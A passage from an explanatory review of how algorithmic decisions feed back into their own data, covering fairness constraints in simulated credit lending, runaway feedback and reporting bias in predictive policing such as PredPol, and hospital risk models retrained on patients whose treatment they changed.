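If repayment raises a score by 37.5 points and rejection doesn't change it, the borrower's break-even point is the same as that of the four-to-one bank, so any lending beyond the bank's own choice lowers expected scores. If repayment raises a score by 150 points and rejection lowers it by 50, the bank could lend to people up to twice as likely to default as to repay without doing harm on this measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected credit application can lower a score in reality, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. A 50-point penalty for rejection is hard to reconcile with that description, because it is a third of the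 penalty for default.

Valdrighi and colleagues mainly asked whether a fairer policy can also benefit the bank. They compared policies that give different weights to fairness, let each policy change people's scores once, and then applied the same policy to the new scores. When fairness meant improving the position of the worse-off group, policies with a low weight on fairness were poor choices for everyone. With a gain of 75 points, for example, cutting the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 improved the bank's results in the second round and reduced rejections of Black applicants.

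The bank gains because someone just below its break-even point who repays becomes a profitable customer, while the bank can refuse a second loan to someone who defaults. Under these costs, the argument for a slightly lower threshold holds whenever repayment raises scores at all, however far a default lowers them. The comparison also covers only the second round, so it doesn't count the extra first-round defaults against the lower threshold. This hardly matters for a very small cut, because loans at the break-even point cost the bank nothing on average, but that reasoning doesn't cover a cut as large as 75 points.

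When fairness was defined as narrowing the gap between the groups, the bank also accepted fewer white applicants, who made up 88 percent of the population. It lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its second-round results were best when it put no weight on fairness.

In a third test, repayment did not raise a borrower's score and default still lowered it by 150 points, so lending could only hurt borrowers' scores. A bank that judged itself by profit had no reason to lend more, but one that judged itself by the accuracy of its decisions did, because people whose scores had collapsed were easier to reject correctly. An institution that tracks only its model's accuracy could therefore mistake harm to its borrowers for progress.

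### Running the model for many rounds

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness is not Static*, extended the one-round model to many rounds. Their software, Google's ML-fairness-gym, simulates an institution making one decision after another. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes the lending version as highly simplified. At each step, the bank sees an applicant's score and group and accepts or rejects them. Whether an accepted applicant repays is random, with a probability that depends on their score, and the program then raises or lowers that score. The bank uses the outcomes of its past loans to set its acceptance thresholds. Applicants can return for further loans.

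In a demonstration supplied with the software, the bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps, which gives it outcomes for people it would otherwise have rejected. It then picks the most accurate threshold or thresholds. A default costs this bank as much as a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, such a bank would lower the expected score of every borrower with a repayment probability between 0.5 and 0.67, even without a fairness rule. The guarantee that profit-seeking does no harm therefore depends on how cautious the bank is assumed to be.

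Over several rounds, the label rule becomes important too. Because repayment depends on the current score, a default raises a person's chance of defaulting next time, and a repayment lowers it. Gains and losses can then build up. In an invented example, each 75 points change the chance of repayment by 0.1, and the bank lends to everyone twice, with the original score changes of +75 for a repayment and −150 for a default. Someone who starts with a 0.6 chance of repaying loses 15 points on average in the first round and 19.5 in the second. Someone who starts with a 0.7 chance gains 7.5 and then 9.75.

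If the bank instead rejects people whose chance of repaying is below 0.5, it turns the first person away after a default, when their chance is 0.4, and they lose no more points. The average change in the second round is now a gain of 4.5 points, because only those who repaid the first time borrow again. But four in ten have lost access to credit, and because rejection leaves scores unchanged, they cannot borrow again unless the bank lowers its threshold.

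Srinivasan reports that, in the long runs, a bank that followed equality of opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank would have. As a result, the group's scores fell further and the gap between the groups widened, but the group also received significantly more loans. Whether the rule helped depends on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or by access to credit, and the simulation cannot determine which measure is right.

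Srinivasan presents the overlending as a confirmation of the one-round result. It does agree with the theory, because Liu and colleagues proved that equality of opportunity can lead a bank to lend too much. In their credit data, however, only demographic parity led to overlending. The long runs therefore add a case in which equality of opportunity, the milder rule, also widens the gap.

The second finding is that a bank can satisfy equality of opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose that in year 1 the bank accepts 50 percent of the people in each group who would repay, and in year 2 it accepts 80 percent. Group A has 100 such people in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group B has 300 in year 1 and 100 in year 2. Over the two years, the bank accepts 290 of the 400 in group A (72.5 percent) but only 230 of the 400 in group B (57.5 percent), a gap that an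 auditor who checked each year separately would miss.

*ML fairness gym* (Listik, 2020) briefly summarises two other cases included in the software. In college admissions, applicants can pay to manipulate their scores. In attention allocation, which resembles planning police patrols, an institution with too few inspectors chooses which sites to inspect for harmful incidents.

Other models with repeated decisions suggest that no fairness rule is good or bad in general. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes Xueru Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the same rule can have opposite effects depending on the circumstances. In their model, acceptance could give people a "leg-up" that helped them become qualified, but it could also reduce the motivation of people who expected to be accepted anyway. Imposing fairness helped only when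 the leg-up was stronger.

### When approvals affect who applies

In the models so far, people keep applying however often the bank rejects them. The lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each group's application rate depend on its average wealth and recent approvals. An approval makes further applications from the group more likely, but this effect fades to about 14 percent of its initial size after two decision steps. Richer groups also apply more, and the effect of wealth lasts.

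The starting population consists of 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on the UCI Adult dataset, a public extract of US census records. The dataset covers income and demographics but not borrowing, so the program also gives each person a loan size and a probability of default, which stay fixed. A borrower who repays gains wealth in proportion to the loan, and the lender earns interest. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the loan amount.

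The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning. Palit and colleagues compared a standard learning method with a performative one, which accounts for how the lender's decisions change who applies. They gave the lender a goal besides profit, concerning either wealth or acceptance rates among people who would repay. The lender trained for 1,000 episodes and then operated for another 3,000, each with 200 decision steps. They averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the results for the performative method.

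| Lender's second goal | Profit (millions) | Gap in average wealth | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Narrow the wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Raise total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| Narrow the gap in acceptance rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Raise the lower acceptance rate | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
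| Raise the sum of acceptance rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |

The wealth gap between men and women nearly closed only when the lender aimed to narrow it, which reduced profit by about a third. Aiming to narrow the gap in acceptance rates had almost the same result as pursuing profit alone, because the lender soon treated creditworthy men and women alike and the goal no longer affected its decisions. But men started out wealthier and applied four times as often, so they received four times as many loans per person.

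The figure of 208 makes the result look better than it is, because men ended up far ahead in some runs and women in others, and these gaps partly cancel out in the average. The standard deviation across the ten runs is 1,329, but ten positive numbers averaging 208 can't have a standard deviation above about 660, so some of the gaps must be negative. The result for narrowing the wealth gap is more reliable, because men's and women's wealth grew at nearly the same rate with little variation between runs.

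The team also counted the people who never received a loan. Under the three goals based on acceptance rates, which they class as equality of opportunity, 15 to 26 percent of each group never got one. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell, to as little as 1.8 percent, while the share of men rose to between 9 and 12 percent. Under the wealth-based goals, nearly everyone got a loan at some point, though 6 percent of men did not when the goal was total wealth. This is a weak test of inclusion, however, because a single loan in 3,000 episodes is enough to pass it.

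The application rule accounts for much of the inequality. With the standard learning method, the lender ended up approving almost everyone in most versions, yet men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. Treating all applicants the same cannot produce equal results when one group applies far more often and every application is a chance to gain. Whether richer people really apply for more loans of this kind would have to be checked against real data. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a different rule, in which members of a social network leave the loan market depending on how fair they think it is.

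### A default that costs the borrower nothing

In Eutopia's wealth equation, neither defaulting on a loan nor being refused one changes a person's wealth. A loan can therefore raise a person's wealth but never reduce it. In the earlier formula, d and the borrower's break-even point are both zero. Even a person with a 5 percent chance of repaying gains from a loan on average.

Suppose that a repaid loan adds 10 units of wealth and a default costs the borrower nothing. A borrower with a 0.3 chance of repaying then gains 3 units on average. If a default instead cost 20 units, twice the gain from repaying, as Liu and colleagues assumed, the borrower would lose 11 on average. Lending to this borrower would therefore count as inclusion in Eutopia but as harm in the one-round model.

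The lender still loses money on each default, so the assumption does not make it approve everyone automatically. The table shows that lending more widely reduced the lender's profit, but the model leaves out any harm to the people who defaulted. This omission also makes the figure of 15 to 26 percent hard to interpret. The simulation treats all of those people as having missed out, but some may have had such a high risk of default that a loan would have left them worse off.

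If default had a cost, equal acceptance rates would probably still fail to close the wealth gap, because that result comes mainly from men applying more often. But the case for serving everyone would probably no longer hold. Palit and colleagues explain that a lender with a wealth-based goal has a reason to serve everyone, since each unserved person is a missed chance to create wealth. With a cost of default, that reason would apply only to people above the break-even point.

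Palit and colleagues write that their wealth-gap goal "finally refutes the delayed impact of fairness". The harm Liu and colleagues described was a fall in a group's average score as borrowers defaulted. No group's wealth can fall in Eutopia, so the simulation cannot refute or reproduce that result. It shows one group falling behind because the other's wealth grows faster, which is a separate problem.

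The conclusion also fits a pattern that Creager and colleagues (2019) noticed in this field. Papers usually propose a model of how a population changes, show that an ordinary policy leads to unfairness in that model, and then present a fair policy that does better. Researchers test the fair policy in a model they wrote themselves, so a lender with different borrowers may not see the same benefit.

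### Measuring which assumptions matter

When nobody knows the right values for a simulation's assumptions, a sensitivity analysis can still show which assumptions matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs this analysis automatically and ranks the assumptions by their influence. The paper tests the tool on lending, scores that predict opioid misuse, and predictive policing.

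The lending version uses the same kind of credit-score data as Liu and colleagues and thresholds based on the work of D'Amour and colleagues. It varies five settings:

- the lending rule (maximum profit or equality of opportunity)
- the bank's loss on a default relative to its profit on a repaid loan (eight values from 3 to 10)
- the points gained on repayment (four values from 8 to 20)
- the points lost on default (four values from 16 to 40)
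- the way in which scores shift (three versions)

This gives 2 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 combinations. The tool simulated each one repeatedly until the average result was stable, for 6,844 runs in total. She and her colleagues measured the gap between the groups' acceptance rates at each step and recorded its largest rise above the starting level. They then fitted a regression that predicts this rise from the five settings and pairs of settings.

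| Setting or pair of settings | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lending rule | 76.5% |
| Bank's loss on default | 8.7% |
| Lending rule combined with bank's loss | 8.7% |
| Lending rule combined with points lost on default | 1.4% |
| Points lost on default | 1.4% |

The gap grew less when the bank simply maximised profit. The regression coefficients also imply that the other settings hardly mattered for such a bank, because their effects cancel out almost exactly. They did matter under equality of opportunity, where the gap grew more if borrowers lost more points for defaulting. A developer who had already chosen that rule would therefore want a different ranking of the settings. Once the lending rule is excluded, the bank's loss accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining variation and the points lost on default for about an eighth.

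The outcome measure may favour the profit-maximising bank. It counts only increases in the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, so a bank that starts with a large gap can score well by keeping it. Suppose one bank's gap goes from 30 percentage points to 32 and another's from 5 to 15. The first bank scores better, with an increase of 2 points rather than 10, although its gap is always at least twice as large. The ranking of settings could change if the measure were the size of the gap or the average credit score of the disadvantaged group.

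A sensitivity analysis also covers only the range of values chosen for it. In FairSense, the borrower's break-even point runs from 44 percent, when repayment adds 20 points and default removes 16, to 83 percent, when repayment adds 8 and default removes 40. This range includes the two-to-one ratio from the one-round model but not Eutopia's assumption that default removes no points, since the smallest penalty in FairSense is 16. The small share for points lost on default therefore doesn't mean that a simulation can safely leave the penalty out.

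The method is fast enough for routine use. Simulating all 768 combinations took 2.3 hours. A subset of 135, chosen so that every possible trio of values appeared at least once, took 24 minutes and gave nearly the same ranking. Palit and colleagues could use the same method to find how large a default penalty would have to be before their preferred policy no longer looked best.

She and her colleagues say that they did not validate the simulation against the real world. That would mean running a real lending system under many settings, which they call extremely challenging and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their conclusions with earlier analyses and found that the lending results agreed with those of Liu and colleagues. But the two studies share a dataset and the assumption that scores rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. Their agreement is therefore weak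 evidence about real borrowers, though it does suggest that the program works as intended, which is verification in Sargent's sense.

### What credit records could add

Credit bureaus could help measure how a loan affects a borrower's score, because they follow the same people for years. Simply comparing scores before and after a default would exaggerate the effect. Many people default because they have lost a job or fallen ill, and their scores might have dropped even without the loan as they missed other payments.

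A better comparison would use applicants just above and just below a lender's threshold. The two groups are nearly alike except that only those above it got the loan, so later differences in their scores would mostly reflect the loan itself. The estimate would combine the gains of those who repaid with the losses of those who defaulted, and include any harm from rejection. It would apply to people near the existing threshold, who are the first to get loans when a fairness rule lowers it. Demographic parity can lower it much further, as in the example of the applicant with a 0.57 chance of repaying. To estimate the effect on people that far below the existing threshold, a lender would need results from an experiment or from another lender with a lower threshold.

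## Predictive policing: simulations beside a field trial

Police records are incomplete in the same way as a lender's, since a patrol finds drugs only on the people it stops. But records of crimes such as burglary and car theft depend less on where police patrol, because victims report them. Researchers distinguish these reported crimes from discovered crimes, which officers find themselves. Much of the dispute over predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen, is about which kind of record the software learns from.

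Most of the research concerns PredPol, which professors at UCLA developed and released in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and ranks them by the crime it expects on the next shift. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published a formula for the expected crime rate λ in a box at time t:

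λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum covers its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each one immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It doesn't include residents' race or income, but it assumes that the records are a complete and accurate list of crimes.

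### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, asked what this algorithm would do with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate where people use drugs, they built a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents matching the city's demographics, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many of them used drugs. The estimated rate varied little across the city. But in the police records, two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

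Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This part of the study included no feedback, and the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in the records.

A second run simulated the effect of patrols on the data by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed in a location whenever the algorithm targeted it. The extra crimes went into later forecasts, which increasingly placed most crime in the targeted locations. Lum and Isaac chose the 20 percent figure, so the run shows how the algorithm responds to extra detection, but not how much extra crime patrols find.

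Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession. The objection affects only the comparison with true drug use. The feedback follows from the 20 percent rule, so it would appear wherever the drug users lived.

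### The loop as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day, an officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of balls for district A is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

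Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, and every patrol in either district finds a crime.

| Patrol | Chance of drawing A | District drawn | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | A | 4, 1 |

After three draws of A in a row, District A has an 80 percent chance of getting the next patrol. The probability of this sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and three draws of B are equally likely. Half of all runs therefore reach a four-to-one split after three patrols, although the districts are identical.

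When crime rates are equal, each area's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. With one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With more starting balls, the final share tends to stay closer to the starting share. For the two areas of Oakland with the most drug records, Ensign and colleagues started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each past incident. If those areas had equal crime rates, the first would continue to get about 62 percent of the patrols.

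If the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. But at those rates, B's share would take about 288,000 daily patrols, or nearly 800 years, to reach two-thirds, according to a rough calculation that starts with ten balls for each district and ignores random variation. When districts are this similar, luck in the early draws matters far more than the difference in rates.

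The loop runs faster in the Oakland simulation, where the estimated rates are 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Each ball also has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, which imitates software that learns mainly from recent records. The busier area should get 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share approaches 100 percent. By a similar rough calculation, this share rises from 62 percent to only about 67 percent in the first six months, and to about 94 percent after 1,000 days.

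### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records from places that officers visit often. In their urn model, the simulation draws a second ball after an officer finds a crime, and adds a new ball only if the two draws have different colours.

Suppose both districts have a 10 percent crime rate, but A gets 90 of every 100 patrols. Officers find nine crimes in A and one in B. Under the new rule, they keep each record from A with a probability of 10 percent and each record from B with a probability of 90 percent. On average, that leaves 0.9 records from each district, so the urn no longer favours A. Another option is to keep every record but give less weight to those from places that officers patrol more often.

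The same filter can be applied to crime records before PredPol processes them, without changing the software. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, PredPol's allocation of patrols without the filter fluctuated wildly and did not converge to the correct shares. With the filter, it fluctuated around the correct shares but was still very noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, the filtered records will still exaggerate A's share of crime.

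Real police forces also receive reports from the public, which arrive from both districts every day. Ensign and colleagues found that combining these reports with the crimes that patrols discover reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Their equations imply a large reduction. When the two kinds of record have equal weight, the busier Oakland area eventually gets about 60 percent of the patrols instead of 100 percent, close to the correct 56.7 percent. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, district B eventually gets 53.6 percent, compared with a correct share of 52.4 percent.

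The remaining error is small because, in the model, victims in every district report crimes at a rate that matches the true crime rate.

### When victims report at different rates

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) dropped that assumption. It used a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

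The team simulated six years of crime that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data. On each of the following 189 days, it picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. They repeated this 50 times and compared the results with those of a model given data on every crime.

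The table lists the survey rates and, from the results, the lowest true crime rate at which the model trained on reports picked a square. The rates in the last column are expected crimes per square per day, in a simulated population one-fortieth the size of the real one.

| District | Victims per 1,000 residents in six months | Share who reported | Reports per 1,000 residents | Lowest crime rate picked, on average |
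|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |

Usaquén had more victims per resident than Kennedy but fewer reports. The model predicted only 20 percent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, and 126 percent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be among the 50 predicted hot spots. These errors arise without feedback, since the simulated patrols neither find nor prevent crimes.

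One remedy is to divide the forecasts in each district by that district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but often picked the wrong squares. Dividing every forecast in a district by the same number leaves their order unchanged, and when there are few reports, that order is partly due to chance. If 13 percent of victims report, and one square has 20 crimes while a second has 10, the second will produce at least as many reports as the first about a third of the time.

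Reporting bias may also affect different people from those affected by bias in discovered crime. Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. The US research they review also does not support a simple assumption that predominantly Black communities report least.

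Few cities have a survey this detailed, and even this one recorded where victims lived rather than where the crimes happened. Without such a survey, police cannot easily tell low crime from low reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares crime records across similar places, but notes that differences in those records are not estimates of missing crime.

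### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from the field trial that Mohler and colleagues had run. The trial took place between November 2011 and January 2013 in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department: Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, with the source picked at random each day, and officers did not know which it was. Excluding days when the analyst was absent left 124, 152 and 234 days from the three divisions.

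The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. The analysis of arrests covered every type of offence. The table shows arrests inside the boxes, with the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood scaled up to match the larger number of analyst days there.

| Division | Analyst's boxes: Black, Latino, white | Algorithm's boxes: Black, Latino, white | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
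|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2, 23, 8 | 9, 37, 15 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 9, 19, 6 | 15, 31, 11 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 71, 25, 6 | 158, 44, 6 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

When the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests in them roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime in those boxes, since arrests per crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests, either inside the boxes (p = 0.40) or across whole divisions (p = 0.70).

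The result for whole divisions is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the change in the Black share of arrests within about 1.5 percentage points of zero. But only about 3 percent of arrests on analyst days, and 6 percent on algorithm days, took place inside the boxes, so even a large change in the Black share of those arrests would hardly affect the share for the whole division.

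Inside the boxes, there were too few arrests to rule out a substantial change. The same kind of calculation, averaging over the three divisions, gives an increase of about 6 percentage points in the Black share of arrests, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1 to +14. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024) raise a similar concern in *Predictive Policing*, pointing out that arrests of Black people in Foothill's boxes rose 4.5-fold, compared with less than twofold for Latino and white people. The 4.5-fold rise was from two arrests to nine, which is weak evidence of bias, but counts this small also mean that the test could detect only large changes.

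The trial also compares the algorithm with analysts who worked from the police department's own information. If both sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods, the make-up of arrests would not differ between the two. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased in the first place, and that it does not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

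The trial was originally meant to measure crime. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's boxes and by 3.5 percent with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews crime programmes, describes the 7.4 percent as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original trial, explain that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better than the analysts.

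### Does the trial contradict the simulations?

| Study | Training records | Length | Do patrols change later records? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Police records of drug crime | 1 year | Only in the second run | Who experiences targeted policing |
| Ensign and colleagues | Discovered crime, alone or with reports | 1,000 days (urn), 1 year (PredPol) | Yes | Each area's share of patrols |
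| Akpinar and colleagues | Reported crime | 4 years of training, 189 days of forecasts | No | Predicted and true hot spots |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Mostly reported property crime | 167 to 239 days per division | Possibly, but under both methods | Ethnic make-up of arrests |

The trial could not have detected a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analyst alternated in the same division, so any records that patrols generated on an algorithm day were available to both afterwards. Feedback would have affected both sets of maps, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A bank that randomises applicants while retraining a single model has the same problem. To test for feedback, a police department would have to keep each division on one method and compare the divisions over time.

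The trial was also short. Even in the Oakland urn, which is updated only with discovered crime, the average share of patrols shifts by about five percentage points in six months. Feedback should be weaker still in a system that relies mainly on reported burglaries, because patrols add few such records. An arrest for drug possession in one of the boxes would not have raised the burglary forecast there.

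The results do conflict with Lum and Isaac's broader claim that their conclusions apply to any predictive policing algorithm that uses unadjusted police records. Their simulation of feedback depends on patrols adding to the records that train the software. Brantingham and colleagues objected that when the software learns from victims' reports, any feedback leads police towards places where people ask for help. Lum replied that the Oakland data also came from crime reports, including incidents that did not end in an arrest, and that reports are biased too if some communities call the police less often.

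The first part of that reply is weak, because buyers rarely report drug sales to the police, so records of drug crime depend heavily on what officers look for. The second part is stronger, and the Bogotá simulation supports it. Both sides also agree that the riskiest case is software that learns from arrests, or from crimes that officers have discretion over. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be justified there.

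### Evidence from cities that used the software

The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black and Latino residents than their city or county as a whole. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team also developed a version that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

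These figures measure exposure to patrols, which the Los Angeles analysis of arrests left out. They do not show whether the targeted places had more crime or whether a feedback loop had formed. In the 11 places where The Markup could obtain arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a PredPol prediction. This may be because officers often ignored the predictions, which would break the loop, but nearly every department refused to release the data needed to check.

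*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures what happens when officers receive a prediction. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million people added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used. This changed the boxes officers saw, but the software kept calculating boxes under the old settings in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers received before the change with boxes the old settings would have sent them afterwards, adjusting for earlier crime.

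Telling officers to patrol a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30 percent. Crime showed no sign of moving to neighbouring boxes. Recorded traffic incidents rose, but the increase was significant only at the 10 percent level. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people for serious violent crime did not clearly change. The effect on arrests for traffic incidents was disproportionately large for Black people. These estimates compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

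The drop in crime matters for the simulations because it can reverse the feedback loop. Suppose two boxes each have ten reported burglaries a month. If a patrol in the first box prevents three of them, that box has seven recorded crimes to the second's ten, and the software sends the next patrol to the second box. If the patrol instead discovers three drug offences that nobody would have reported, and these are included in the training data, the first box has thirteen recorded crimes to the second's ten, and the patrol stays there. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the types of crime in the training data.

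Reported crime also depends partly on patrols. Calls about gunshots, which PredPol used as training data, rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes per shift. Residents may be more willing to call when officers are nearby, or officers may hear the shots themselves. The rise was about a fifth as large as the fall in serious crime, so the overall feedback in this city was probably negative. But Jabri had no data on where patrols went, and relied partly on these calls as evidence that officers visited the boxes.

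Patrols can also prevent crime while adding almost no discovered crime to the records. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a field trial in Pittsburgh whose models used selected crime reports and emergency calls but no arrests or drug offences. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, and about 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests.

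Other departments saw less benefit. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the city's police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6* from the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The report also describes an analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none of which matched a reported crime. A low match rate is hard to interpret on its own, because boxes are small and shifts are short. In Jabri's data, even the boxes that PredPol picked averaged fewer than one serious crime per 100 shifts.

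None of the three simulations accounts for patrols preventing crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a more recent simulation of Baltimore, also omits this effect and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. According to the paper, the bias could even change direction in longer runs. Modellers could use Jabri's estimates as a starting value for deterrence, and run a sensitivity analysis with a tool such as FairSense to find how strong deterrence must be to stop the runaway feedback.

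## Hospital risk models retrained on patients they affected

Hospital models that predict which patients will deteriorate or die can make self-defeating predictions, where acting on the prediction prevents the predicted outcome. Clinicians respond to an alert, some patients survive because of it, and the records then contain people with alarming test results who lived. A model retrained on these records will underestimate how dangerous such results are without extra treatment. Crime-forecasting software has the same problem. When a patrol prevents burglaries, the police records show less crime in that place, and the software forecasts less crime there.

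### How saved patients change the records

Suppose 100 patients a year arrive with the same test results, and 40 of them would die under usual care. The model triggers an alert for anyone with an estimated risk of 30 percent or more, and the extra treatment that follows prevents half of the deaths. The hospital retrains the model each year on the latest year's records.

| Year | Estimated risk | Alerts? | Deaths | Estimate after retraining |
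|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |

In year 1, the model correctly predicts that 40 patients would die without the alerts, and the alerts save 20 of them. Because only 20 die, the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. Retraining lowers its estimates to remove this apparent error, so the alerts stop, and in year 2, 20 patients die who could have been saved.

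A real hospital would probably see smaller swings, because it would keep older records and adjust treatment by degrees. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, retraining might settle at a score of 30 percent. The score then matches the patient's risk under the treatment it leads to, as in the convergence theorem for retraining, but doctors treat the patient less than they should for an untreated risk of 50 percent.

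Effective treatment can make a dangerous condition look harmless in a hospital's data even before the hospital installs a model. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, tested how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin, which falls when a patient bleeds heavily, did no better than chance, while age did far better. They attribute the haemoglobin result to effective treatment for anaemia, although haemoglobin alone may also be a weak predictor of death within a day.

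Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at zero.

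### Simulating the loop with intensive-care records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated self-defeating predictions using the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (2008 to 2019) and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York (2010 to 2020). The models used demographics, vital signs and laboratory results to predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

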